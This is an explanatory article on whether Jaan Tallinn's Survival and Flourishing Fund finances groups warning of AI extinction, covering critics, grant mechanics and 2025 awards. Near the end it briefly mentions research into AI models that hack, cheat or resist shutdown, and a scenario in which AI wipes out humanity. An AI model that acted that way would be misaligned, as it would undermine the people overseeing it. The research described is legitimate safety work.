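# Does Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund bankroll the AI doom movement?

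## What the claim says and who has made it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grantmaking programme that has recommended gifts to charities since 2019. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype. SFF's own grant list, which Longterm Wiki has copied, includes Tallinn as a funding source. Critics of AI safety campaigning say he uses SFF to fund much of what they call the AI doom movement, the groups that warn of human extinction from AI.

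Those groups work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. With AI, the worry is that developers will build systems more capable than people and permanently lose control of them. Some researchers estimate the chance of catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. But according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026), most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

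Tallinn was involved in the field before SFF existed. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, lists him as a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, and as a board member of the Center for AI Safety. Fortune (2020) named him as a donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He was also an early backer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and of its rival Anthropic.

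Tallinn has stated his views on AI publicly. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter that asked the AI industry for a six-month pause, and Tallinn told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign. In a BBC interview in December 2026 he went further and called for a moratorium on training new models. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that people could keep using existing models under his proposal. International Business Times took its headline, *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026), from his warning in the BBC interview. The accusation concerns what his money buys rather than what he believes.

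Critics often speak of SFF together with Coefficient Giving, a much larger organization that is the largest funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *Holden Karnofsky*. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. Some of its members hold that preventing existential risks should come before more immediate causes. An attack on "effective altruist money" may therefore mean Moskovitz's money, Tallinn's, or both, and much of the accusation's history depends on which is meant.

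### The first totals, 2023

An early form of the charge was about Moskovitz's money. In autumn 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which traced Open Philanthropy's grants to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that placed AI fellows in Senate offices and federal agencies. The critics it quoted were mostly academics who wanted more attention to the harms of present AI systems. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would steer lawmakers towards licensing rules that would entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with which Open Philanthropy had financial and personal links. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that such rules would weigh most on companies with vast resources, and that many of its grantees did not share its worries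 about catastrophe.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whom Fortune (2026) describes as an independent researcher and the writer of the newsletter *AI Panic*, tried to add up the whole field's funding. Her own biographical note lists her field as communication research and gives no employer. In a December 2023 article, she put effective altruist funding of work on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars. She argued that a small circle of donors had inflated the field, and that it looked like a popular movement but was really a top-down one. She gave Open Philanthropy the leading role. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she called it the main funder of effective altruism and said it chose AI safety as a priority in 2016.

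Her figure later doubled because she added $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. In a post on X, preserved in a public collection of bookmarks called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two summaries, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, had left that sum out. With it included, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. More than half of the lower total therefore belongs to one organisation. Tallinn co-founded the institute, but that doesn't mean he funded it, and the $665 million isn't a measure of how much SFF gave to anyone.

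### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The accusation reached a much wider public in November 2025 through David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In a post on X that cited Weiss-Blatt's research, Sacks argued that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured, and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that Weiss-Blatt had traced much of the money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury had convicted of fraud. Weiss-Blatt said that Open Philanthropy, not Tallinn, was "by far" the largest donor, and Sacks alleged that Open Philanthropy's funding had bought a worldwide publicity campaign.

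Open Philanthropy rejected its portrayal as a source of science-fiction gloom. Its spokesperson told Fortune that technology and scientific progress had greatly improved human well-being, and that AI could speed up science and economic growth while also posing unprecedented risks. "We support thoughtful nonpartisan work to help manage those risks," the spokesperson added, and said that leaders across the political spectrum saw the same dangers. In the statement as Fortune printed it, the spokesperson disputed the organisation's alleged purpose but not the $1 billion figure. The spokesperson was replying only for Open Philanthropy and did not defend or describe SFF.

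As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries also have different governments, media and labour markets, any of which may explain the gap, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of charitable grants. The theory also fits poorly with what people say they fear. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism and defends it, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. If there was a campaign to make Americans afraid of extinction, these findings suggest it had little success. None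 of this bears on the narrower claim that a few rich donors pay for the groups. Adelstein did not deny that claim, but replied that wealthy people's agreement about a risk is no argument against the risk.

Sacks had his own interests in the argument. He has long pressed for light regulation of AI, and his firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology. By April 2026 he had left his White House post and started an AI-focused super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. These facts are relevant to why he emphasised the charge, but they do not make it false, since the grant records that Weiss-Blatt used are public.

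Weiss-Blatt made the accusation against SFF most plainly in a December 2025 article for the technology site Techdirt. She described the field as "often well-funded by effective altruism billionaires", naming Moskovitz, with Coefficient Giving, and Tallinn, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as examples. In the same sentence, she made an exception for the article's subject, Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants to end the development of advanced AI. She said the group ran on volunteers and lacked such backing. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), her later review of a documentary film for the same site, describes a well-oiled machine behind "AI panic" but is less specific about who funds it.

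### The Bull Moose Project report, 2026

The sums grew again in spring 2026, when the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group on the American right, published *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report on effective altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic. Its executive summary says this "donor class" had already deployed $5.9 billion and had promised another $37.8 billion, much of it through pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away their shares. The summary focuses on Moskovitz, attributing to him $3.9 billion in grants and $135 million in political donations. It also names LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Bankman-Fried. It doesn't mention Tallinn or SFF, although it includes Anthropic's investors in its accusations and Tallinn was one of the first of them.

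The summary describes the $43 billion as a flow of capital into left-of-centre causes, regulatory campaigns and political spending, so the figure does not measure money for groups that warn about extinction. Most of the total is money that nobody has yet given. The group's documents are also inconsistent about the purpose of the $5.9 billion already spent. The summary puts political giving at $611 million, about a tenth of that amount. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the group's president, Buzzetti, says the whole sum, rounded up to $6 billion, went to support Democrats and left-wing causes. Critics and funders have fairly similar views on the prospect of a large increase in donations. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the head of Coefficient Giving said donations could reach around $40 billion a year if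 Anthropic and OpenAI went public and donors gave away a tenth of their assets annually.

The New York Post picked up the report within days. Its article, which the technology blog Pixel Envy quotes and criticises in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, said that "doomers have been spending a fortune" and repeated the report's totals. The Bull Moose summary describes the $611 million as political giving, but the Post says it also covers AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, so its version mixes campaign donations with charitable grants.

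The Post's main source was Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, who told the paper that a "huge ecosystem" was pushing "AI doomerism" without regard for the consequences. His Washington Examiner opinion article, *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, called the campaign for a moratorium a gift to China. Build American AI belongs to Leading the Future, a super PAC that raised $125 million in 2025. The Post did not tell its readers this, as Pixel Envy pointed out. Leading the Future's contributors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity. All three have something to lose from strict rules on AI. The Bull Moose Project shares an address with the Conservative Partnership Institute, an organisation led by President Trump's former chief of staff, and has financial connections to it.

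On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Pixel Envy interpreted the whole dispute as a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic over who gets to write the rules. That interpretation fits the super PACs better than it fits SFF, whose main donor wants both companies to stop training new models.

### Charges against Tallinn himself

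A separate complaint is that Tallinn's stake in Anthropic creates a conflict of interest, and this concerns him far more directly than the Bull Moose figures do. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reported that Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, of $124 million in 2021, and that he is an observer on its board. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The article conceded that three downgrades by SaferAI suggest its grades are not simply friendly, but objected to an early investor in a company paying for a body that evaluates it. This complaint is in some tension with the charge that Tallinn finances a campaign against the AI industry, though someone who has invested in a company can still want the law to restrain it.

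The Philadelphia Inquirer named Moskovitz and Tallinn as the AI safety movement's "most influential donors" and noted that both were early investors in Anthropic. The super PACs say that the movement promotes regulation that would favour Anthropic. Coefficient Giving declined to comment to the newspaper, and Tallinn did not respond.

"Doom money" is a summary of these charges, not a quotation. A web search for the phrase with SFF's name turns up no critic who used it. The closest phrases have other targets: Sacks wrote of "propaganda money", The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* called Open Philanthropy a "key funder of AI doomerism", and a podcast interview with Weiss-Blatt about the field as a whole was titled *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*.

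### Four statements to check

Aside from the parts about Moskovitz, Anthropic and the Democratic Party, the claim about SFF consists of four statements that public records can support or contradict.

1. The money is Tallinn's and he controls it. These are two separate matters, because a donor can let other people choose. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities in any way he saw fit.

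2. The money goes mostly to groups concerned with extinction from AI. The answer depends partly on where one draws the line. Weiss-Blatt's map of the field has university laboratories and blogs on it as well as campaigners.

3. The money pays for pause groups, organisations whose main demand is to halt or ban the development of more powerful AI. Tallinn's own call for a moratorium makes this plausible, but Stop AI shows that such a group can exist without a billionaire.

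4. The money is a large part of the movement's funding. Weiss-Blatt's judgement that Open Philanthropy gave by far the most rules out first place for SFF, and leaves open whether its share is a third of the total or a twentieth.

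## How Tallinn's money reaches a group, and who decides

Tallinn's fortune began with Skype, the internet calling service, and grew through investments in technology companies. He was an early investor in the AI laboratory DeepMind, now part of Google, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (2026). His largest holding is in Anthropic. In early 2021 Dario Amodei, one of its founders, sought investment from Tallinn and others, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026).

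Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, said the offering was creating enormous fortunes for its founders and investors. Деловые ведомости, the Russian edition of the Estonian business daily Äripäev, which compiles the country's rich list, valued all of Tallinn's assets at €15.5 billion after the offering, up from €10.3 billion a few months earlier (*Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic*, 2026). Faisal put the Anthropic stake alone at about $18 billion without giving a source. Äripäev's estimate for all his assets is roughly $17–18 billion, so Faisal's figure is probably a little high for one holding, unless the shares rose once trading began.

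Either figure is far larger than what he gives through SFF. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, or about 0.2% of his fortune at the November valuation. SFF was already making grants in 2019, two years before he invested in Anthropic, so returns from that investment cannot have funded the earliest rounds.

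### His priorities and his stake in Anthropic

SFF gives applicants a statement of Tallinn's philanthropic priorities, and the people who approve its early grants are supposed to take those priorities into account. AI dominates the plans for 2026, with two of the three panels in the main round assigned a question about it. SFF also announced three smaller rounds of $2–4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and said it wanted to fund new kinds of work. It justifies even the self-enhancement round by arguing that people need to keep pace with AI, which "could entirely replace the human species" if humanity is careless.

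In a BBC interview in December 2026, Tallinn explained why he wanted a moratorium on AI training. He argued that AI capabilities are growing exponentially because developers increasingly use AI to build more AI. "That process needs to stop," he said (Dina, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, 2026). Daily Baltic reported that he worried models could begin to improve themselves without human intervention. He cited the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

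Dina noted that people commonly suspect the industry's warnings of being hype for the product, or suspect the biggest developers of wanting rules to protect their lead. Both suspicions would apply to Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, because either the hype or the rules could raise the value of his shares.

A halt to training would hurt Tallinn financially, because investors price Anthropic largely on models it has yet to build, and he has more to lose than most. In Äripäev's radio programme *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal* (2026), the compilers of the rich list said that Anthropic made up most of his assets. They thought he could be worth €25–30 billion in 2027, depending on the share price. Someone who cared only about that price would be unlikely to ask governments to stop the company from training its next model, or to welcome it when they blocked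 a finished one.

One weakness in the reply is that under Tallinn's proposal Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, save the cost of training new ones and face no new competitors. It is hard to know whether that would make up for the lost growth. The dates are better evidence of his sincerity. He already put the chance of human extinction through an AI catastrophe at a double-digit percentage in 2011, according to Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026), ten years before he bought into Anthropic. The stake therefore can't have caused his alarm, though it still gives him a conflict of interest.

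### From application to grant

SFF distributes most of Tallinn's money through the S-process (the "S" stands for "simulation"), which turns several evaluators' numerical judgements into grant amounts.

An organisation starts by submitting an application form, which SFF accepts all year. Individual researchers need a charity to receive the money on their behalf. Companies can apply too, and SFF may recommend an investment in them instead of a grant.

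The form also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, a quick early grant that later counts against the amount the full round recommends. Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, decide on these requests. Each weighs SFF's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own view of the applicant. Tallinn gave Scott Aaronson $200,000 to distribute as a speculator. Most successful applicants receive the money within a month.

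Applicants also normally need a Speculation Grant to enter the full round. SFF says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. This means that almost nobody reached the evaluators without a Speculator's approval, not that 95% of applicants succeeded. The exceptions are applications that an evaluator adds personally, which rarely happens.

SFF calls these evaluators Recommenders. It draws up a list of candidates with the funder, then invites them. The panel changes from round to round. Twelve people served in 2025, three of them anonymously. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but they don't have to evaluate each one fully.

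For the applications they evaluate, Recommenders enter a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good one more dollar would do at a group, given how much the group has already received. The curve usually falls. For example, the first $100,000 may pay for the only researcher on a project, while the tenth $100,000 may pay for something the project could do without. The Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves as the round goes on.

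Tallinn enters his own curve for each Recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct one more dollar. The software combines his curves with theirs by simulating many ways of dividing the decisions among the Recommenders. In 2025, Tallinn could then make final adjustments to the amounts.

At the end of a round, SFF publishes the amount it recommends for each group, which may differ from what the group is finally paid. Tallinn may not complete a grant if the paperwork proves too difficult, and any earlier Speculation Grant is subtracted from the recommended amount. If the Speculation Grant was larger than the recommendation, the group keeps it. This happened in 2025 to the Center for AI Safety, which speculators had awarded $433,911 before the full round recommended $289,000.

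### A worked example

This example uses invented names and numbers and simplifies SFF's calculation. Suppose Tallinn has $500,000 to give, in steps of $100,000. Two Recommenders, Ada and Ben, are judging a laboratory, a campaign and a training course. They score how much good each successive $100,000 would do.

| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
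| Ada: laboratory | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ada: campaign | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ada: course | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben: laboratory | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: campaign | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben: course | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Tallinn scores the two Recommenders in the same way. He values letting Ada direct her first, second and third $100,000 at 10, 8 and 6, and letting Ben direct his at 9, 7 and 5. At each step, the Recommender with the highest remaining score from Tallinn chooses where the next $100,000 goes.

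Ada chooses first and picks the laboratory. Ben picks the campaign. Ada picks the laboratory again, because she scores its second $100,000 at 6 and the course's first $100,000 at 5. Ben picks the campaign again. On her last turn, Ada picks the course, because she scores the laboratory's third $100,000 at only 2. The laboratory and the campaign end up with $200,000 each and the course with $100,000.

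If Tallinn trusts Ben slightly more and raises Ben's scores by two points, to 11, 9 and 7, Ben gets three turns and Ada two. The campaign then receives $300,000, the laboratory still receives $200,000, and the course receives nothing, even though neither Recommender has changed a score. Tallinn could still fund the course in his final adjustments.

In both versions the campaign does well although Ada thinks little of it. SFF designed the process to favour groups that at least one Recommender is excited about over groups that everyone finds acceptable. In 2025 the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000 even though at least two Recommenders publicly dissociated themselves from it.

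### Tracks, matching pledges and other routes

The 2025 round had three panels, which SFF calls tracks. Six Recommenders sat on the Main Track, which had the broadest remit and the largest planned budget. Three sat on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, and three on the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. Applicants could flag their work for either of the smaller tracks, but Recommenders on all three could consider any application with a Speculation Grant. A group could therefore receive money through the Freedom Track because its Recommenders liked the group, even if the group doesn't work on freedom.

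SFF also added an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages the curves of all the Recommenders and gives each person equal influence. It helps groups with broad support. Of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a research organisation, $676,000 came from this evaluator.

Some of the recommended money, about $9.7 million of the 2025 total, comes as matching pledges, which a group can collect only if other donors give too. SFF introduced the pledges in 2025 to encourage other donors and make groups less dependent on a single source. Applicants who accepted them got a boost in the calculation. Applicants also choose the matching rate. At a rate of 1, Tallinn adds a dollar for every outside dollar, and at 0.25 he adds 25 cents. The Centre for the Governance of AI accepted a $696,000 pledge at a rate of 0.25, so it would have to raise almost $2.8 million elsewhere to collect the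 full amount.

Critics who add up SFF's recommendations can overstate what Tallinn paid, because a group with a pledge never receives the full recommended amount if it fails to find other donors. But pledges also attract other people's money to a group, so what he paid understates his influence.

Some money bypasses the S-process. In 2024 SFF set up an Initiative Committee that makes grants on its own initiative, without applications, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. SFF did not name the committee's members there. No Recommender panel decides these grants, so the committee's membership matters to the question of who controls the money. In 2023 Tallinn also asked SFF to include in its published results $9.62 million in grants that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, had organised.

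Other donors can also use the S-process. Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the payment network Ripple, funded grants in some earlier rounds. In 2025 Tallinn was the only funder.

### How far Tallinn controls the result

Formally, Tallinn has almost complete control. He helps choose the Speculators and the Recommenders, decides how much to trust each Recommender, and can change the amounts at the end. He can also fund groups that the process rejected, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund says funders "need not be limited by the outputs of the S-Process". He and the Recommenders may also talk privately as much as they like.

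It is much harder to establish how often Tallinn overrules his advisers. SFF publishes what each track recommended for each group, but not his curves or his final adjustments. Recommenders can publish their own scores, but those would not show how much weight he gave them.

SFF expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2–4 million in 2025, but it recommended $13.99 million. The Fairness Track had the same estimate and the same number of Recommenders, and it recommended $1.8 million. The average was about $4.7 million for each Freedom Recommender, $2.5 million for each Main Track Recommender and $600,000 for each Fairness Recommender. Tallinn's curves help determine how much each person directs, so the most likely explanation is that he found the Freedom Recommenders much more persuasive than the Fairness ones. If so, his judgement of the three Freedom Recommenders put their track about $10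 million above the top of SFF's estimate.

This gives Tallinn real power, but not the same power as picking the groups himself. However much he trusted the Freedom Recommenders, he would fund only what they thought worth funding, unless he stepped in at the end. Critics are right that Tallinn controls the money, but SFF's records don't contain the evidence needed to show that each grant reflects his personal choice.

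### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025

The recommenders Tallinn trusts may have interests of their own. Two of the six Main Track Recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, are the chief executive and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's recommended award in that round was $1,607,000, one of the larger ones. On those facts alone, it looks as if two evaluators used their positions to fund their own organization.

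The breakdown makes that unlikely. The Freedom Track, on which neither man sat, recommended $1,561,000, or 97% of the total. Their track, the Main Track, recommended $46,000. Even if Tallinn had removed all of the Main Track's money, MIRI would have lost less than 3% of its award. The average of all the Recommenders, which included both men's scores, added nothing to the total.

Some doubt remains, because Recommenders revise their scores after talking to one another, and Bourgon and Soares may have influenced colleagues on the other tracks. One of the three Freedom Recommenders is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether that person has ties to MIRI. MIRI was also due to receive half of a $593,000 award on behalf of the Eisenstat Research Program. The money was for the programme's research rather than MIRI's general use, but Bourgon and Soares's track, the Main Track, recommended $251,000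 of the award even though part of it would pass through their institute.

SFF's announcement of its 2025 round lists the Recommenders but includes no conflict-of-interest policy, such as a duty to declare a tie or abstain. Its 2026 guidance lets Recommenders invite organisations to apply, and it has no such policy either. SFF may well apply rules in private, but the Main Track's $46,000 is a combined figure for six people, so we can't tell from it whether Bourgon and Soares abstained.

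Most of the award was also conditional. Speculators had already granted MIRI $215,000, but the remaining $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, which MIRI could collect in full only by raising the same amount from other donors before the end of 2025.

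## Which groups SFF has funded

MIRI comes closest to the critics' description among SFF's large recipients, and its award was about 5% of what SFF recommended in 2025. Most of the rest also went to work on AI. Those recipients include lobbyists, think tanks, university laboratories and an internet forum, so the "doom" share depends on which of them are counted with MIRI.

### Totals by year

The table adds up the totals SFF announces after each round, as listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 figure comes from that round's own announcement.

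| Year | Total | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | One |
| 2020 | $5.4 million | Two |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | Two |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | Two |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | Two, plus $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | One general, one on AI hardware |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | One |

Without Lightspeed, which had its own evaluators, the 2023 total falls to $32.7 million and 2025 is the largest year. The 2024 hardware round distributed $4.1 million for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", chip features that could let outsiders check how a company uses its processors.

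Funding over the seven years totals about $146 million, not all of it from Tallinn. In the 2019 round he supplied $1.09 million and SFF supplied the other $920,000 from its own funds. In the second half of 2023 the Future of Life Institute put in about $1.5 million. Tallinn was the only funder of the main rounds in 2024 and 2025.

Other cumulative figures are higher. SFF's website gave about $152 million in spring 2026, and Weiss-Blatt counted $216 million in October. A small gap between the website and the round announcements is expected. SFF said in its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) that its homepage would eventually show every grant, including any that a round had not endorsed, while the announcements would omit those.

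The $64 million gap between the website's figure and Weiss-Blatt's is harder to explain. Some of it may be the 2026 main round, which SFF expected to announce in September, but SFF estimated that round at only $14–28 million. SFF often exceeds its estimates, and in 2025 it recommended $34.33 million after predicting at most $20 million. Even so, the 2026 round would have to be more than twice its upper estimate to account for the whole gap. Weiss-Blatt may also have counted money that Tallinn gave outside SFF.

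The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, about 30% of it through the three themed rounds on climate, animals and self-enhancement. Results of those rounds were due by the end of November. If SFF keeps to those proportions, AI's share of the money will fall. However, all three rounds have some connection to AI, and SFF said it was particularly interested in climate and animal projects that use or concern AI.

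### The early rounds

SFF's first list covered a range of causes and did not look like a campaign about AI. The largest award in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) was $300,000 for the Longevity Research Institute. Ought, a nonprofit research lab working on AI tools for reasoning, came second with $250,000. SFF also gave $100,000 to a project called Optimizing Awakening and Kindness, through the Center for Mindful Learning, and $30,000 to the Earth Law Center.

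By late 2020 the largest grants were going to AI research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, received the most, $779,000, followed by MIRI with $543,000. The Future of Life Institute was third, with $347,000 from Tallinn and $23,000 from SFF's own funds.

### The 2025 round by cause

Of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, about 86% was for AI and about 7% for biosecurity, according to an outside tally of 89 recipients. The rest was for causes such as longevity, fertility and forecasting.

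The tally assigned each recipient to one or two causes, based on a brief look at its website and its work over the previous two years. For AI, the low estimate of $28.2 million counted only groups that clearly worked mainly on AI, and the high estimate of $30.6 million added the full awards of groups that did some AI work. The 86% figure uses the midpoint of the two estimates. Even the low estimate is 82% of the round, so a few sorting mistakes would not change the result much.

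The biosecurity money includes the round's fourth-largest award, $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. SecureBio, which also works to prevent pandemics, was due to receive $754,000.

The "AI" category is much wider than work on extinction risk, however. It includes any laboratory that studies bias in today's software, so 86% is an upper limit on the share that could fit the critics' claim.

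### What the AI groups do

The next table groups most AI awards of $500,000 or more by the recipient's main activity. It also includes the smaller award to the Center for AI Safety because the center's lobbying arm received a large one.

| Main activity | Recipients | Recommended | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of extinction and seeking a halt | MIRI | $1.61 million | 5% |
| Forecasts and demonstrations | AI Futures Project, Palisade Research, CivAI | $3.77 million | 11% |
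| Advocacy | AI Policy Institute, Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, Encode | $3.21 million | 9% |
| Policy research | RAND, Foundation for American Innovation, Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford China Policy Lab, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $4.41 million | 13% |
| Technical research and evaluation | PIBBSS, FAR AI, ACS Research, Eisenstat Research Program, METR | $3.78 million | 11% |
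| Forum and journalism | Lightcone Infrastructure, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $2.09 million | 6% |

MIRI used to do mainly mathematical research. It now tries to persuade the public and governments that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone, and it wants an international agreement to stop companies from building such AI.

The AI Futures Project received the round's largest award, $2,035,000. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity. Palisade Research ($1,133,000) runs experiments on whether AI models will hack, cheat or resist being switched off, and publicises the results. CivAI ($600,000) shows officials what criminals can already do with AI, for example by making deepfakes and scam messages. It focuses mostly on misuse by people, so it fits the critics' description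 less well than the other two.

Among the advocates, the AI Policy Institute ($1,635,000) commissions opinion polls and pushes for regulation. The Center for AI Safety does technical research, but it also organised the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. SFF quotes that statement in its 2026 call for applications. The center's Action Fund ($772,000) lobbies in Washington. Encode ($516,000), founded by students, campaigns for AI laws on subjects from catastrophic risk to deepfakes.

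The technical groups are harder to classify. FAR AI ($919,000) studies how to make AI systems reliable, and METR ($548,000) measures what new models can do, often with the cooperation of the companies that built them. Many people in these groups worry about extinction, and that worry is a large part of why donors support them. But they produce research that AI companies can use, and a ban on new models isn't the main demand of either group. A critic would count them as part of the AI doom movement if judging by their motives rather than their activities.

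Lightcone Infrastructure ($1,311,000) runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about AI and extinction developed. Tarbell ($783,000) trains and funds journalists who cover AI. Neither lobbies for a halt, but a critic could reasonably count both as part of the movement because they affect how widely the argument spreads.

### Recipients that fit the label badly

Some awards are hard to describe as doom money, given their recipients. RAND, the policy research organisation that grew out of work for the US Air Force, was due to receive $1,022,000 for its Technology and Security Policy Center. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that wants the United States to build technology faster, was due to receive $777,000, after receiving $189,000 in 2023. The foundation does not fit the Bull Moose Project's picture of effective altruist money flowing to left-of-centre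 causes.

Through SFF, Tallinn also funded a smaller grant of $170,000 to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, which studies fairness in AI systems. The lab works on the kind of present harm that the academics in Politico's 2023 article wanted taken more seriously.

All of Cornell's award came from the Fairness Track, whose panel favored different groups from the other panels. The eight groups in the table's first three rows were due to receive $8.59 million in total. The three Fairness Recommenders contributed $5,000 of that, all for CivAI. The Freedom Track contributed $4.15 million, the Main Track contributed $3.79 million, and the rest came from the average of all the Recommenders. The Fairness Track directed so little money overall that its preferences hardly affected the round.

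Two of the three Freedom Recommenders, Nell Watson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, had served on that track the year before, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Tallinn has therefore returned to some of the same advisers, so the track's support for campaigning groups may not be a one-year accident.

### Narrow and broad definitions

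If the "AI doom movement" means groups that chiefly warn of extinction and seek a halt, MIRI is the only clear case among the large awards, and the share is 5%. The share rises to 25% with the forecasters, demonstrators and advocates, and to 31% with Lightcone and Tarbell as well. Counting everything that concerns AI gives the 86% figure.

The 25% figure seems the fairest one for judging the critics' claim. It covers groups that try to change public opinion or the law because of what AI might do, and leaves out those that mainly produce research. Including Encode and CivAI makes it generous to the critics, since both spend much of their time on more ordinary dangers. But it also omits some smaller awards to advocacy groups, such as $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which works on state legislation.

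The narrow share is even smaller without matching pledges. Most of MIRI's award was a pledge, and the rest was less than 1% of the round's unconditional money. The 25% share falls only to 23%, because most of the advocacy groups had no pledges.

*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) simulates what SFF's process would recommend if its budget were $5 million or $15 million larger. With the extra $15 million, METR would gain $1.21 million, SecureBio $950,000 and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund $840,000. MIRI would gain only $160,000 and the AI Futures Project $220,000. The evaluators apparently thought that the two most prominent groups warning of catastrophe already had about as much of Tallinn's money as they could use well, and that AI evaluation and biosecurity could use more. SFF had to extrapolate Tallinn's preferences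 for the last $10 million, so the larger simulation is weaker evidence of what he would do.

### MIRI over time

Some entries under MIRI's name in SFF's lists were for AI Impacts, a separate research project that used MIRI as its receiving charity. In 2019 these were MIRI's only entries, and AI Impacts was awarded $100,000. AI Impacts appeared under MIRI's name again in late 2023, with recommendations of $341,000. Adding up the lists by receiving charity therefore counts both amounts as MIRI's.

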